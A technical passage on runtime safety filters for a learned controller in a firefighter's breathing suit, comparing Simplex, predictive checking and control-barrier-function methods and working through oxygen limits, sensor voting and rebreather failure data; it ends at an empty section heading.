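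The switch can also trip when it doesn't need to. During the development of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Nobody can run the same experiment with carbon dioxide, because the gas impairs the judgement the experiment relies on. Life-support designers would have to derive the margin from physiology and equipment delays.

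### Checking the backup at run time

Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be difficult, especially for a nonlinear system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks during operation:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with commands meant to keep the system safe.
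3. A decision module simulates the sequence. If disturbances could change the outcome, it computes all the states that could follow.
4. If the whole sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous one.
5. The module sends the first stored command to the hardware and keeps the rest.

The backup can be a neural network or any other unverified program, because an error in its plan only leads to a rejection. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem shows that the main controller keeps full control if it only proposes commands from which the system can recover, the backup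 always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. In one case study, neural networks steered simulated F-16s across a circle. They caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly, but with the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

Every second, the suit's planner produces a sequence of commands covering the next 15 to 20 seconds. If the planner misses its deadline, the reinforcement-learning policy supplies a new command instead. It might be better to use a stored plan that passed its check a second earlier.

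However, this method requires a command sequence that stays safe even if the hardware repeats the last command forever. A sequence that ends with a car parked meets this condition, but one that ends with a constant oxygen flow doesn't, because the wearer's consumption changes and the tank eventually runs out. For a breathing system, the sequence would have to end in a feedback rule that adjusts the flow, and the safety guarantee would cover only a limited time.

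The plan must also remain safe if the wearer's exertion changes suddenly. Over 20 seconds, the difference between resting and peak oxygen consumption shifts the oxygen fraction by about 1.1 percentage points in the 4-mole suit, and the allowed band of roughly 16.5 to 23.5 per cent is wide enough for that. In the 10-litre loop it shifts the fraction by about 11 points, more than the width of the band, so no fixed 20-second sequence of oxygen commands could be safe for every level of exertion.

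### Predicting and rejecting

A filter can also check the main controller's planned next steps. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan describe a filter that requests this plan and computes a range of states guaranteed to include every possible outcome. It accepts the plan if all those outcomes lead back to a region where a proven backup can take over. Otherwise the system follows the last accepted plan back to that region, and the backup takes control permanently. Designers can instead let the main controller resume once the system reaches that region, without losing the safety guarantee.

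This filter can enforce rules about time and order as well as limits on the current state. For example, a rule could let carbon dioxide stay above 0.5 per cent for no more than two minutes. The filter would count the seconds and treat the count as part of the state. This could let the suit's scrubber cool briefly while preventing a long exposure.

How much computation the filter needs depends on how much the designers have proved beforehand. A short prediction is often enough if the backup can recover from many states, but if it can recover from only a few, the filter has to predict further ahead. The range of possible outcomes widens with each step, and a filter that overestimates this range will reject commands that would have been safe.

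All of this depends on the model being accurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. It also notes that a planner can favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. A filter that uses the same model is likely to approve those actions, so the filter should have its own model, preferably a simpler one that engineers built from mass balances rather than from the controller's training data.

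### Checking AI interventions in the Columbus module

A German research project called (K)ISS has applied predictive checking to the life support of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. In *Qualitative Monitoring of the Consequences of AI Solutions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tappe, Kelm and colleagues describe a program that ranks possible responses to a fault. Another program first works out which combinations of fans, valves and cooling units could bring the module back within its limits.

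The ranking program uses a qualitative model, which replaces exact numbers with broad categories. A temperature might be "too low", "normal" or "too high", and rising, steady or falling. Simple rules describe causes and effects, such as the astronauts' activity warming the cabin and a cooling unit cooling it. The program builds a tree of the states that could follow each response and gives risk points to states that are outside the limits or moving towards them. It doesn't need a detailed simulation of the module, and often none exists.

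Tappe and colleagues tested the program on an invented accident in a simulated environment. In it, an experiment leaks gas, the pressure rises above its threshold, a cooling unit and a cabin fan fail, and the hatch is closed. The program compared five responses, with total risk scores from 78 to 172, and chose the one with the lowest score.

That choice is questionable. According to the settings listed in the paper, the winning response switches on only one cabin fan and one temperature control valve. It leaves off both cooling units and the fans that supply air to the module and return it. The response scored well largely because it left the airflow and pressure unchanged, although the pressure was already too high. The model covers temperature, humidity, airflow and pressure but omits oxygen and carbon dioxide, so it can't penalise a response that leaves people in a closed module without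 fresh air. A different model could fix this, but any predictive check will miss hazards that its designers left out of the model.

Speed is another limitation. The program needed just under 30 seconds to examine 2,066 states. With ten responses it took about 100 seconds, and with one more variable about 240. Tappe and colleagues say this currently rules out using the program in systems that need a quick response. They also say they were still working out how to measure the quality of the predictions.

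### Correcting as little as possible

The suit's filter uses the fourth method. If the controller commands 6 grams of oxygen a minute and the limits allow at most 4, the filter sends 4, whereas a Simplex switch would send the backup's command, which might be 1. A minimal correction usually changes gradually as the system approaches a limit, so it avoids chatter. But it needs a good state estimate, a formula for how each command affects each limit, and enough time to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

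Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, argue that when a system has to work close to its limits, switching abruptly to a cautious backup may keep it safe but stop it from doing its job. Their alternative, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. It simulates the backup manoeuvre to find how close the aircraft is to the edge of the safe region, then sets a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, at 1 the backup has full control, and in between the aircraft receives a blend. The method avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step.

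Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. There were few tests, and an aircraft's response is probably easier to model than a firefighter's oxygen use. Still, the flights show that a gradual intervention can enforce firm limits on real hardware.

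Abrupt trips are a problem for a system like the suit, because venting keeps pushing its oxygen fraction towards the fire limit. Kingston and Johnston estimate that, at leak rates they consider typical, the suit would go from ordinary air to the limit in about 8 to 25 minutes. It could therefore spend much of a long deployment close to the limit, where a Simplex switch might trip repeatedly.

### Choosing for a slow process and a fast one

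| Method | What the filter needs | Main advantage | Main drawback in life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Stored minimum, maximum and rate of change | Easy to verify; works without sensors | The same flow can be safe or dangerous depending on the state |
| Simplex | State estimate, safe set and verified backup | Simple response that engineers can test beforehand | Abrupt trips; no resting state for the backup |
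| Black-box Simplex | Accurate model and an initial safe sequence | No need to prove the backup safe | Stored commands soon become outdated in a small loop |
| Predict and reject | Model of every relevant hazard | Can enforce rules about duration and order | Often slow; misses whatever the model omits |
| Minimal correction | State estimate and the effect of each command on each limit | Small, gradual changes | Harder to verify; has to finish its calculation at every step |

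Carbon dioxide builds up slowly in a spacecraft cabin. If four people were exercising hard in a 100-cubic-metre cabin with the scrubber switched off, the level would rise by about 0.4 percentage points an hour, based on the preprint's production rate for heavy exertion. Starting from fresh air, it would take more than an hour to reach 0.5 per cent. A crew would have time to investigate in an emergency, and it is acceptable for the filter to act abruptly.

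For this case, fixed limits and a latched Simplex switch seem the best choice. The backup could run the scrubber at its highest setting until the level was well below the threshold. A false trip would use some extra power and cause a little wear, which is acceptable in exchange for a design that engineers can verify thoroughly. A predictive check would be worth adding for rare commands with lasting effects, such as taking a scrubber out of service. Even if the check took 240 seconds, carbon dioxide would rise by less than 0.03 points while it ran.

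One second of full flow from the oxygen valve would raise the oxygen fraction in a 10-litre breathing loop by nearly 6 percentage points, more than twice the margin between ordinary air and the fire limit. A filter that waited for the oxygen sensor to react would act too late, so it has to check each command before the valve opens.

For the small loop, the designer should start with a clamp that limits the oxygen delivered in any second as well as the average flow. At 6.4 grams a minute, the oxygen fraction can rise by at most about 0.7 percentage points a second. Within the clamp's limits, minimal correction is the better method, because it can trim the flow repeatedly without closing the valve abruptly or switching to a less efficient backup. A stored plan could cover a missed deadline, but only for a second or two. Even with the clamp, a faulty controller could raise the oxygen from its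 level in ordinary air to the fire limit in about four seconds, so the small loop probably needs a control cycle much shorter than the one second planned for the suit.

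## Calculating the permitted oxygen command

Minimal correction needs a rule for how much oxygen the valve may deliver at any moment. The suit's filter uses a control barrier function, which gradually reduces the permitted flow as the suit's oxygen fraction approaches the limit of 23.5 per cent. A filter that passed every command until the suit reached the limit, and only then closed the valve, could overshoot. At full flow the oxygen fraction rises by about 0.6 percentage points a second, so a filter that acted once a second could exceed the limit by that much.

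Kingston and Johnston take the method from research on driver assistance. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues used it to keep a simulated car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead.

### The barrier and its condition

A barrier function, written h, turns the state of the system into one number. The number is positive inside a limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. For the suit's fire limit, the barrier is

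$$h = 0.235 - x$$

where x is the oxygen fraction. In ordinary air h is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points of margin. The filter controls how fast this margin may shrink, by requiring that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \kappa h \ge 0$$

Here dh/dt is the margin's rate of change, which is negative when oxygen is rising, and κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may therefore shrink each second by at most κ times its current size. With κ = 0.05 per second, the oxygen fraction may rise by 0.125 percentage points a second at 21 per cent, by 0.05 points a second at 22.5 per cent, and not at all at 23.5 per cent.

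Suppose a faulty controller always asks for as much oxygen as possible, so the margin shrinks as fast as the filter permits. Then

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

With κ = 0.05, the margin halves about every 14 seconds but never reaches zero. After a minute, the suit's oxygen fraction is about 23.4 per cent. If a disturbance pushes the fraction past the limit, h becomes negative and the condition requires the fraction to fall. These results assume that the filter acts continuously and has exact state measurements.

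Some earlier methods required that dh/dt never be negative, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive inside the limit. In the suit, that rule would prevent oxygen from ever rising, so a fraction that dropped to 19 per cent could not return to 21. Other methods apply the rule only at the limit itself, but the command then changes abruptly there and may chatter. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) also point out in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* that such a rule is hard to enforce because the boundary has no volume. The κh term avoids these problems because it is loose far from the limit and tightens smoothly near it.

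### Finding the nearest permitted command

The condition usually leaves a range of permitted commands. The filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{cand}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_j}{dt} + \kappa_j h_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every limit } j$$

In this formula, u<sub>cand</sub> is the candidate command and U is the range of commands the actuators can carry out. "Arg min" means the value of u that minimizes the expression after it. If the candidate satisfies every condition, that value is the candidate.

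This calculation is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance subject to linear conditions. The conditions are linear only if each command's effect on the rates of change is proportional to the command. Kingston and Johnston expect the suit's computer to solve the program in under a millisecond.

Their version of the formula leaves out U, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) includes. Without U, if the suit is well past the fire limit, the nearest "permitted" command could be a negative oxygen flow, which no valve can deliver. With U, the program may have no solution, and the filter needs a separate plan for that case.

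### Deriving the oxygen bound

To apply the condition, the designer needs the formula for how injection changes the oxygen fraction, which the clamp example used without its derivation. Suppose the suit holds n moles of gas, so it holds nx moles of oxygen. The valve injects u moles a second, the wearer consumes r, and the exhaust valves release v moles of mixed gas. Assume that the gas mixes instantly, that humidity is steady, and that the scrubber removes carbon dioxide as fast as the wearer produces it. Then the amount of oxygen and the total amount of gas change at the rates

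$$\frac{d(nx)}{dt} = u - r - xv, \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = u - r - v$$

By the product rule, d(nx)/dt equals n dx/dt plus x dn/dt. Substituting both rates gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{(u - r)(1 - x)}{n}$$

The vent flow v cancels out because releasing mixed gas leaves its composition unchanged. The oxygen fraction rises only when the valve injects more pure oxygen than the wearer consumes. The calculation therefore works even though the suit has no sensor for the flow through its exhaust valves.

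Since h = 0.235 − x, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as x rises. The barrier condition becomes

$$-\frac{(u - r)(1 - x)}{n} + \kappa\,(0.235 - x) \ge 0$$

and solving for u gives the most oxygen that the filter may permit:

$$u \le r + \kappa n\,\frac{0.235 - x}{1 - x}$$

The first term replaces what the wearer consumes. The second is an extra allowance that shrinks to zero at the fire limit.

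For an example, take n = 4 moles and r = 0.00125 moles a second, which is the consumption of 0.075 moles a minute from the earlier calculations. Let κ be 0.05 per second. The values of κ and r are only illustrative, and Kingston and Johnston give no value for κ. The controller asks for the valve's full flow of 1 gram per second. At 21 per cent oxygen, the bound is

$$u \le 0.00125 + 0.05 \times 4 \times \frac{0.025}{0.79} \approx 0.0076 \text{ moles per second}$$

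A mole of oxygen weighs 32 grams, so the filter cuts the flow from 1 gram per second to about 0.24. At 22.5 per cent oxygen it permits about 0.12, and at 23.5 per cent it permits 0.04, which matches consumption. The planner's reasonable command from the earlier example, 3.6 grams a minute, is 0.06 grams per second, and the filter would not reduce it until the suit reached about 23.3 per cent.

The clamp from the previous section allows at most 6.4 grams a minute, or about 0.11 grams per second, which is stricter than the barrier until oxygen in the suit reaches about 22.7 per cent. With these numbers, the clamp would limit a faulty controller first, and the barrier would take over for the last 0.8 percentage points.

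### Choosing κ

The next table shows the most oxygen that the fire limit permits, in grams per second, for three values of κ.

| Oxygen fraction | κ = 0.01 per second | κ = 0.05 per second | κ = 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 2.07 (more than full flow) |
| 22.5% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 23.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A small κ makes the filter intervene early, so the controller can't use all of the range below the limit. If the exhaust valves lose the equivalent of 0.5 litres a minute and κ is 0.01, the filter stops permitting full replacement at about 22.8 per cent oxygen, and the bag slowly shrinks. With κ = 0.05, this doesn't happen until about 23.4 per cent.

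With a large κ, the filter interferes less but leaves little time to correct a mistake. At κ = 0.5, it passes even a full-flow command unchanged in ordinary air and allows the margin to halve every 1.4 seconds. The designer should probably start from the slowest part of the protection, such as the oxygen sensor, and choose κ so that the margin changes little in the time that part takes to respond.

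The extra allowance also depends on the size of the loop. In a 10-litre loop with 0.4 moles of gas, it is a tenth as large, and with κ = 0.05 the filter permits 0.06 grams per second at 21 per cent. If an engineer moved the software to the smaller loop but forgot to change n, the filter would permit 0.24 grams per second, and the effective κ would be 0.5.

### Adding the lower limit

The filter also has to stop the controller from supplying too little oxygen. Kingston and Johnston define the barrier for this limit as the inspired partial pressure of oxygen minus its floor of 0.16 atmospheres. The designer can use the oxygen fraction instead, with an equivalent floor of about 0.1655 at sea level, because rescaling a barrier changes dh/dt and κh by the same factor.

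This conversion treats the suit's pressure as constant, which is close enough. The breathing bag has a stiffness of 50 to 200 pascals per litre, according to the preprint, so even a 5-litre change in its volume alters the pressure by at most 1 per cent of an atmosphere.

With h = x − 0.1655, the same steps as before give the least oxygen that the filter may permit:

$$u \ge r - \kappa n\,\frac{x - 0.1655}{1 - x}$$

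Together the two bounds leave an interval. For κ = 0.05 and the same consumption, in grams per second, it is:

| Oxygen fraction | Least permitted | Most permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% (the floor) | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 17% | 0.005 | 0.54 |
| 21% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 22.5% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 23.5% (the ceiling) | 0 | 0.04 |

The filter leaves a candidate command unchanged if it is inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. For the oxygen valve alone, the quadratic program therefore reduces to a clamp whose limits change with the state. The filter needs no optimisation software, and the clamp is much easier to verify than a numerical solver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive a similar rule for linear systems with more complicated limits.

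The interval always contains r while the oxygen fraction is between the floor and the ceiling. As long as the valve can match the wearer's consumption, these two limits always permit at least one command.

Meeting the lower limit doesn't restore a normal oxygen level, though. If the controller fails and sends zero for the rest of the mission, the filter does nothing until oxygen in the suit falls to about 17.1 per cent, and then lets it settle near 16.5 per cent. The limit on bag volume would probably take effect earlier, at about 18 per cent, because the bag empties as the wearer uses up the oxygen. Either way, the wearer could spend a long time with too little oxygen for hard work. The suit would need an alarm or a backup controller to bring the level back up.

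The bag limit takes a similar form. If V is the bag's volume in litres and a mole of gas fills about 25 litres, then

$$u \ge r + v - \kappa\,\frac{V - V_{\min}}{25}$$

Here the vent flow does not cancel, so the filter has to estimate it. The bag's volume also changes with every breath. If the wearer draws 2 litres in two seconds from a bag holding 3 litres more than its minimum, a filter that treated this as a real loss of gas would require more than the valve's full flow. The designer should use the volume averaged over a whole breath, which delays the response by a few seconds.

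### Filtering three commands together

The suit's filter handles oxygen injection, fan speed and scrubber bypass in one program, so "nearest" depends on the units. Suppose the filter had a carbon dioxide limit and could meet it either by speeding up the fan by 100 revolutions a minute or by reducing the bypass from 0.5 to 0.14. The squared changes are 10,000 and about 0.13, so the filter would almost always move the bypass instead of the fan. Dividing each command by its full range gives a fairer comparison. The designer can then add weights, for example to make the filter less likely to slow the fan.

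The barrier condition for carbon dioxide is not linear because it contains a product of two commands. The flow through the scrubber is the fan's flow multiplied by the share that doesn't bypass the scrubber. One remedy is for the filter to set the scrubber flow as a single command, which a separate, simple rule then converts into a fan speed and a damper position.

Giving each actuator its own filter would avoid some of this, but spacecraft simulations provide evidence against it. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) simulated five small craft inspecting a larger one from 2,000 starting positions. One filter for all five kept the craft within every limit in every run. With a separate filter on each craft, about 9 per cent of the runs failed, because each filter treated its own craft as free to manoeuvre and had no information about what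 the others had to avoid. The suit's actuators interact at least as closely, since they all act on the same gas.

### Limits that respond late

Opening the oxygen valve changes dx/dt immediately. With other limits, such as the suit's limit on cumulative oxygen dose, the command takes effect only through an intermediate quantity. Injection raises the oxygen level, and a high level then adds to the dose second by second. The rate of dose depends on the oxygen level but not directly on the injection rate u, so u doesn't appear in dh/dt. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that whether a condition without u holds depends entirely on how the system evolves by itself. The filter can check such a condition but can't choose a command that satisfies it.

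*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) extends the method with a chain of conditions. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before the command appears. It is 1 for the oxygen fraction and 2 for the dose. For a relative degree of 2, the chain is

$$\psi_1 = \frac{dh}{dt} + \kappa_1 h, \qquad \frac{d\psi_1}{dt} + \kappa_2 \psi_1 \ge 0$$

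The filter treats ψ<sub>1</sub> as a second barrier and enforces the condition on the right, which does contain the command. The guarantee holds only if h and ψ<sub>1</sub> both start at zero or above, so it doesn't cover a system that starts within its limit but is moving towards it too fast.

Temperature shows how this works. Let T be the temperature of the gas around the wearer's face and B the temperature of the air leaving the canisters. Suppose that T may not exceed 45 °C and that it follows B with a lag of about a minute:

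$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{B - T}{60}$$

These figures are illustrative. Opening the bypass reduces the heat from the scrubber, which slowly lowers B, which then lowers T. With h = 45 − T, requiring ψ<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 means that

$$B \le T + 60\,\kappa_1\,(45 - T)$$

The limit on the wearer's air temperature now sets a limit on the canister air temperature, and this second limit falls as the wearer's air warms. With κ<sub>1</sub> = 0.05, B can be at most 65 °C when T is 35 °C, and at most 55 °C when T is 40 °C.

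The canisters may not cool as fast as the limit on B falls. At B = 65 and T = 35, the wearer's air warms by half a degree a second, so the limit falls by one degree a second. Kingston and Johnston put the suit's thermal time constants at 100 to 1,000 seconds. If the canister has a time constant of 300 seconds and the gas entering it is at 35 °C, the canister cools by only about 0.1 degrees a second, even after the scrubber stops producing heat. The filter would then have no command that satisfies the condition. Choosing κ<sub>1</sub> = 1/60 solves this, because B then has a fixed limit of 45 °C and the filter opens the bypass well before the wearer's air gets hot.

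In general, the designer has to replace the stated limit with a smaller safe set that accounts for what the actuators can do. In 2016, Ames and colleagues left open how to do this for actuators with limited range. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) gives ways to construct such a set, and Mousavi and colleagues provide tests for whether suitable values of κ exist for linear systems.

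Dunlap and colleagues build the allowance into the barrier itself. Their 12-kilogram spacecraft has thrusters that push with at most 1 newton in each direction, and it must stay at least 10 metres from the craft it inspects. Thrust changes its speed at once but its position only later, so the barrier limits the approach speed to

$$\sqrt{2a\,(d - 10)}$$

where d is the distance in metres and a is the deceleration that the thrusters can guarantee. That is roughly 0.08 metres per second squared, so a craft approaching at 1 metre per second has to start braking about 6 metres before the limit. A barrier for the suit's temperature could subtract the heat still stored in the canisters in the same way.

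### Why the tank doesn't belong in the filter

Because Kingston and Johnston's filter covers every hard limit, it also covers the oxygen tank and the soda lime. A barrier works badly for supplies like these. If m is the mass of oxygen left and h = m, the condition becomes

$$u \le \kappa m$$

With κ = 0.05 per second and consumption of 0.04 grams per second, the filter does not affect normal breathing until 0.8 grams of oxygen remain, which is 20 seconds' supply. It then holds the flow below what the wearer needs. A much smaller κ would only start the rationing sooner. At κ = 1 per half hour, the filter would begin to give the wearer too little oxygen with 30 minutes' supply still in the tank. Similarly, the filter could save soda lime only by letting carbon dioxide build up.

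Dunlap and colleagues had the same problem with fuel. They left the fuel limit out of the barrier filter because enforcing every other limit requires being able to fire the thrusters. A latched switch instead hands control to a backup controller while there is still enough fuel to reach an orbit that takes no fuel to maintain. A firefighter always needs oxygen, so the closest equivalent is an alarm that sounds while there is still enough left to walk out.

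### From a rate to a fraction per step

The suit's controller issues a new command only once a second, so the filter can limit the margin at the next step instead of its rate of change:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Here k counts the steps and γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. With γ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of the margin remains after one step and at least about 60 per cent after ten. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller γ keeps the system further from the limit, so γ has the same role as κ in continuous time.

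Kingston and Johnston write κ in both formulas, although the two numbers are different quantities. In the continuous condition κ is a rate, with units of one per second. In the step-by-step condition it is a fraction with no units. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) derives the step-by-step condition by sampling the continuous one, which for a constant κ and a step of length Δt gives

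$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-\kappa\,\Delta t}$$

For κ = 0.05 per second and a one-second step, γ is 0.049, so confusing the two does no harm. At κ = 0.5, γ is 0.39. At κ = 2, γ is 0.86, but an engineer who put 2 directly into the step-by-step formula would get

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge -h(x_k)$$

This would let a suit that was 1 percentage point below the fire limit end up 1 point above it a second later.

Changing the length of the control cycle can cause the same kind of error. If an engineer shortened the cycle to 0.1 seconds for the small breathing loop and left γ at 0.05, the filter would let the margin shrink by 5 per cent ten times a second, so κ would be about 0.51 per second. To keep κ at 0.05 per second, the engineer would have to reduce γ to about 0.005. It is safer to store κ in the software and compute γ from the cycle length.

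The step-by-step condition can also be harder to solve. For oxygen alone, it still rearranges into a simple upper bound on u, nearly identical to the continuous one. With several commands and a nonlinear model, however, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* warns that the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver may return an answer that is not the best one. The estimate of under a millisecond is for a quadratic program, so the suit would need a linear approximation of the step to run that fast.

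Finally, the condition applies only at the end of each step, so the system could cross the limit in between. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) deals with this by computing how far the system could move before the next sample and tightening the condition by that amount.

The suit needs a similar correction because of its valve. At the fire limit, the filter permits 0.04 grams per second, which the valve can deliver only in pulses. With one pulse every three seconds, each pulse contains 0.12 grams and raises the oxygen fraction by about 0.07 percentage points before the wearer uses it up. Setting the filter's ceiling at 23.4 per cent instead of 23.5 would keep the pulses from pushing the fraction past the fire limit. In the 10-litre loop, the same pulse would raise the fraction by about 0.7 points, more than a quarter of the margin between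 ordinary air and the fire limit, so the valve would have to deliver smaller pulses more often.

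## Giving the filter sound measurements and enough time

Even if the filter calculates correctly, it can permit a dangerous flow when its measurements are wrong. Its upper limit on oxygen injection depends on the oxygen fraction x, the wearer's consumption r and the amount of gas n. If the measured fraction is lower than the true one, the filter allows too much oxygen and the suit can pass the fire limit. The filter allows too little if the reading is too high, and the wearer can run short of oxygen.

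### Three oxygen cells and one vote

The suit measures oxygen with three galvanic cells. Each is a small battery whose output rises in proportion to the partial pressure of oxygen around it. Kingston and Johnston use the median of the three readings, a method engineers call voting. A plausibility check then rejects any cell whose reading differs from the median by more than 2 per cent.

The median stays accurate when one cell is bad. If the true fraction is 23.5 per cent and the cells read 15, 23.4 and 23.5, the median is 23.4. But suppose two cells have drifted together and the readings are 22.4, 22.5 and 23.5. The median is now 22.5, one percentage point too low. Kingston and Johnston don't specify whether their 2 per cent is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, the check allows a difference of 0.45 percentage points and rejects the only correct cell. If it is in percentage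 points, the check accepts all three cells and the median is still 22.5.

How likely this is depends on whether cells fail independently. *Analysis of recreational closed-circuit rebreather deaths 1998–2010* (Fock, 2013) gives a failure probability of 0.02 for one cell and 0.0004, which is 0.02 squared, for two. A rebreather is a diving set that recycles the diver's breath, much as the suit recycles its wearer's. Fock notes that few or no data exist on failure rates, so these figures are assumptions. Squaring also assumes that the cells fail independently. If one cell failure in ten had a cause that affected all three cells, the probability of losing all three together would be at least 0.002, five times Fock's figure for two cells.

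Sieber, Koss and colleagues warned in *Novel Controller for Rebreather Diving Systems* (2008) that oxygen cells of the same age and production batch often develop the same fault at the same time. Voting can't detect a shared fault because it only compares the cells with each other.

### Cell failures in diving rebreathers

Rebreathers have relied on a vote among three oxygen cells since 1968, so their accidents are the best evidence on how the suit's cells might fail. Clarke's *The Siren's Call of Rebreather Oxygen Sensors* describes a near-fatal US Navy accident in which water condensed on the cells and sealed each one off from the gas in the loop. As each cell used up the oxygen trapped under the water, its reading fell, regardless of how much oxygen the diver was breathing.

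In the accident, the rebreather stopped adding oxygen and the diver got no alarm. In later tests of the same rebreather, the oxygen sensor cells began to fail after two to three hours, and it added oxygen continuously. Navy investigators simulated the control logic and found that two blocked cells out of three could cause either outcome, with only a 50 per cent chance of an alarm. They rewrote the alarm logic and changed the orientation of the cells.

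Clarke's *How Will You Try to Kill Me?* describes a recording from another rebreather in which two cells were failing. The computer classed the one working cell as faulty and ignored it, then kept adding oxygen to raise the readings of the two failing cells. The suit's median could lead to the same error.

A loose connection or a film of water can make a cell give false readings temporarily. The cell then works normally again, so an investigator may find nothing wrong with it. According to the diving publication Undercurrent, the consultant Nigel Jones believes that such temporary faults cause many unexplained rebreather deaths.

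The death statistics don't show how common this is. Fock counted 181 recreational rebreather deaths from 1998 to 2010, and attributed 31 to too little oxygen and 7 to too much. Tillmans, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Recreational and technical rebreather fatalities and diving safety status*, confirmed 241 deaths from 2013 to 2022. They had too little information to analyse 124 of them, and judged that lack of oxygen probably caused 21. Neither review counts cell failures separately, and lack of oxygen has other causes. In one case Fock describes, the diver entered the water with the electronics switched off.

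An old oxygen cell may be unable to register high oxygen levels. This common fault matters to a diver whose rebreather runs at up to 1.3 bar of oxygen, but it would matter much less in the suit, which stays near 0.2 bar. Using cells of the same age is more worrying, as are condensation and heat, because the suit's gas is warm and the wearer's breath is nearly saturated with water.

### One estimate for the controller and the filter

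Kingston and Johnston describe no separate sensors for the filter, so it presumably uses the same state estimate as the planner. If so, a single fault, such as a wrong oxygen reading, could make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The estimator may catch some errors because it also tracks the amounts of oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour in the suit, and the oxygen fraction has to agree with them. But no sensor measures nitrogen or the flow through the exhaust valves, so the estimator could attribute a cell's drift to a change in venting or consumption.

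The filter gets its consumption estimate from the learned metabolic model. If heat raises the pulse and the model treats this as a sign of hard work, both the planner and the filter receive a wrong estimate. A fault in an oxygen cell can also affect the estimate, because the oxygen reading is one of the model's inputs.

The network also keeps learning during a deployment, from the differences between the estimator's predictions and the sensor readings. Kingston and Johnston limit the risk by penalising changes to the weights that matter most to the original training, capping the learning rate at a tenth of its original value, and stopping learning when the estimator's uncertainty is high. They intend the network to adapt to slow sensor drift, but if two cells drift slowly together, the uncertainty may not rise at all, and the network could learn a false rate of consumption from them.

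Wang and colleagues make a similar point about learned models that use the same internal representation to predict and act. Sharing data and representations exposes both functions to the same failure. They add that a model's evaluation of a policy is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that policy.

### How far a wrong input moves the ceiling

The size of these errors follows from the oxygen formula. If hats mark the filter's estimates, the most oxygen it permits is

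$$u \le \hat r + \kappa n\,\frac{0.235 - \hat x}{1 - \hat x}$$

Suppose a faulty controller always asks for the maximum. The oxygen fraction stops rising when the permitted flow equals what the wearer really consumes. If the filter's estimate of consumption is twice the true value and its reading of x is correct, that happens when

$$r = 2r - \kappa n\,\frac{x - 0.235}{1 - x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x - 0.235}{1 - x} = \frac{r}{\kappa n}$$

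With the earlier values of 0.00125 moles a second for r, 0.05 per second for κ and 4 moles for n, the right-hand side is 0.00625 and x settles near 0.240. The suit stays half a percentage point above the fire limit for as long as the error lasts. The clamp of 6.4 grams a minute doesn't prevent this, because the flow is then only 2.4 grams a minute.

If the cells read one percentage point low and the consumption figure is right, the filter holds the reading at 0.235 and the true fraction at 0.245. With both errors, the fraction settles near 0.250.

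In a 10-litre loop with the same κ, doubling the consumption estimate would let the fraction settle at about 28 per cent, because the same surplus goes into a tenth of the gas. The one-point cell error would still add only one point.

Errors in the other direction can let oxygen fall below the floor. If the cells read one point high and the controller sends no oxygen, the filter lets the true fraction fall to about 15.5 per cent. That supplies 0.15 atmospheres of inspired oxygen instead of the required 0.16. If the network reports rest when the wearer is at peak exertion, the fraction settles at about 15.4 per cent.

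### Delays between the gas and the filter

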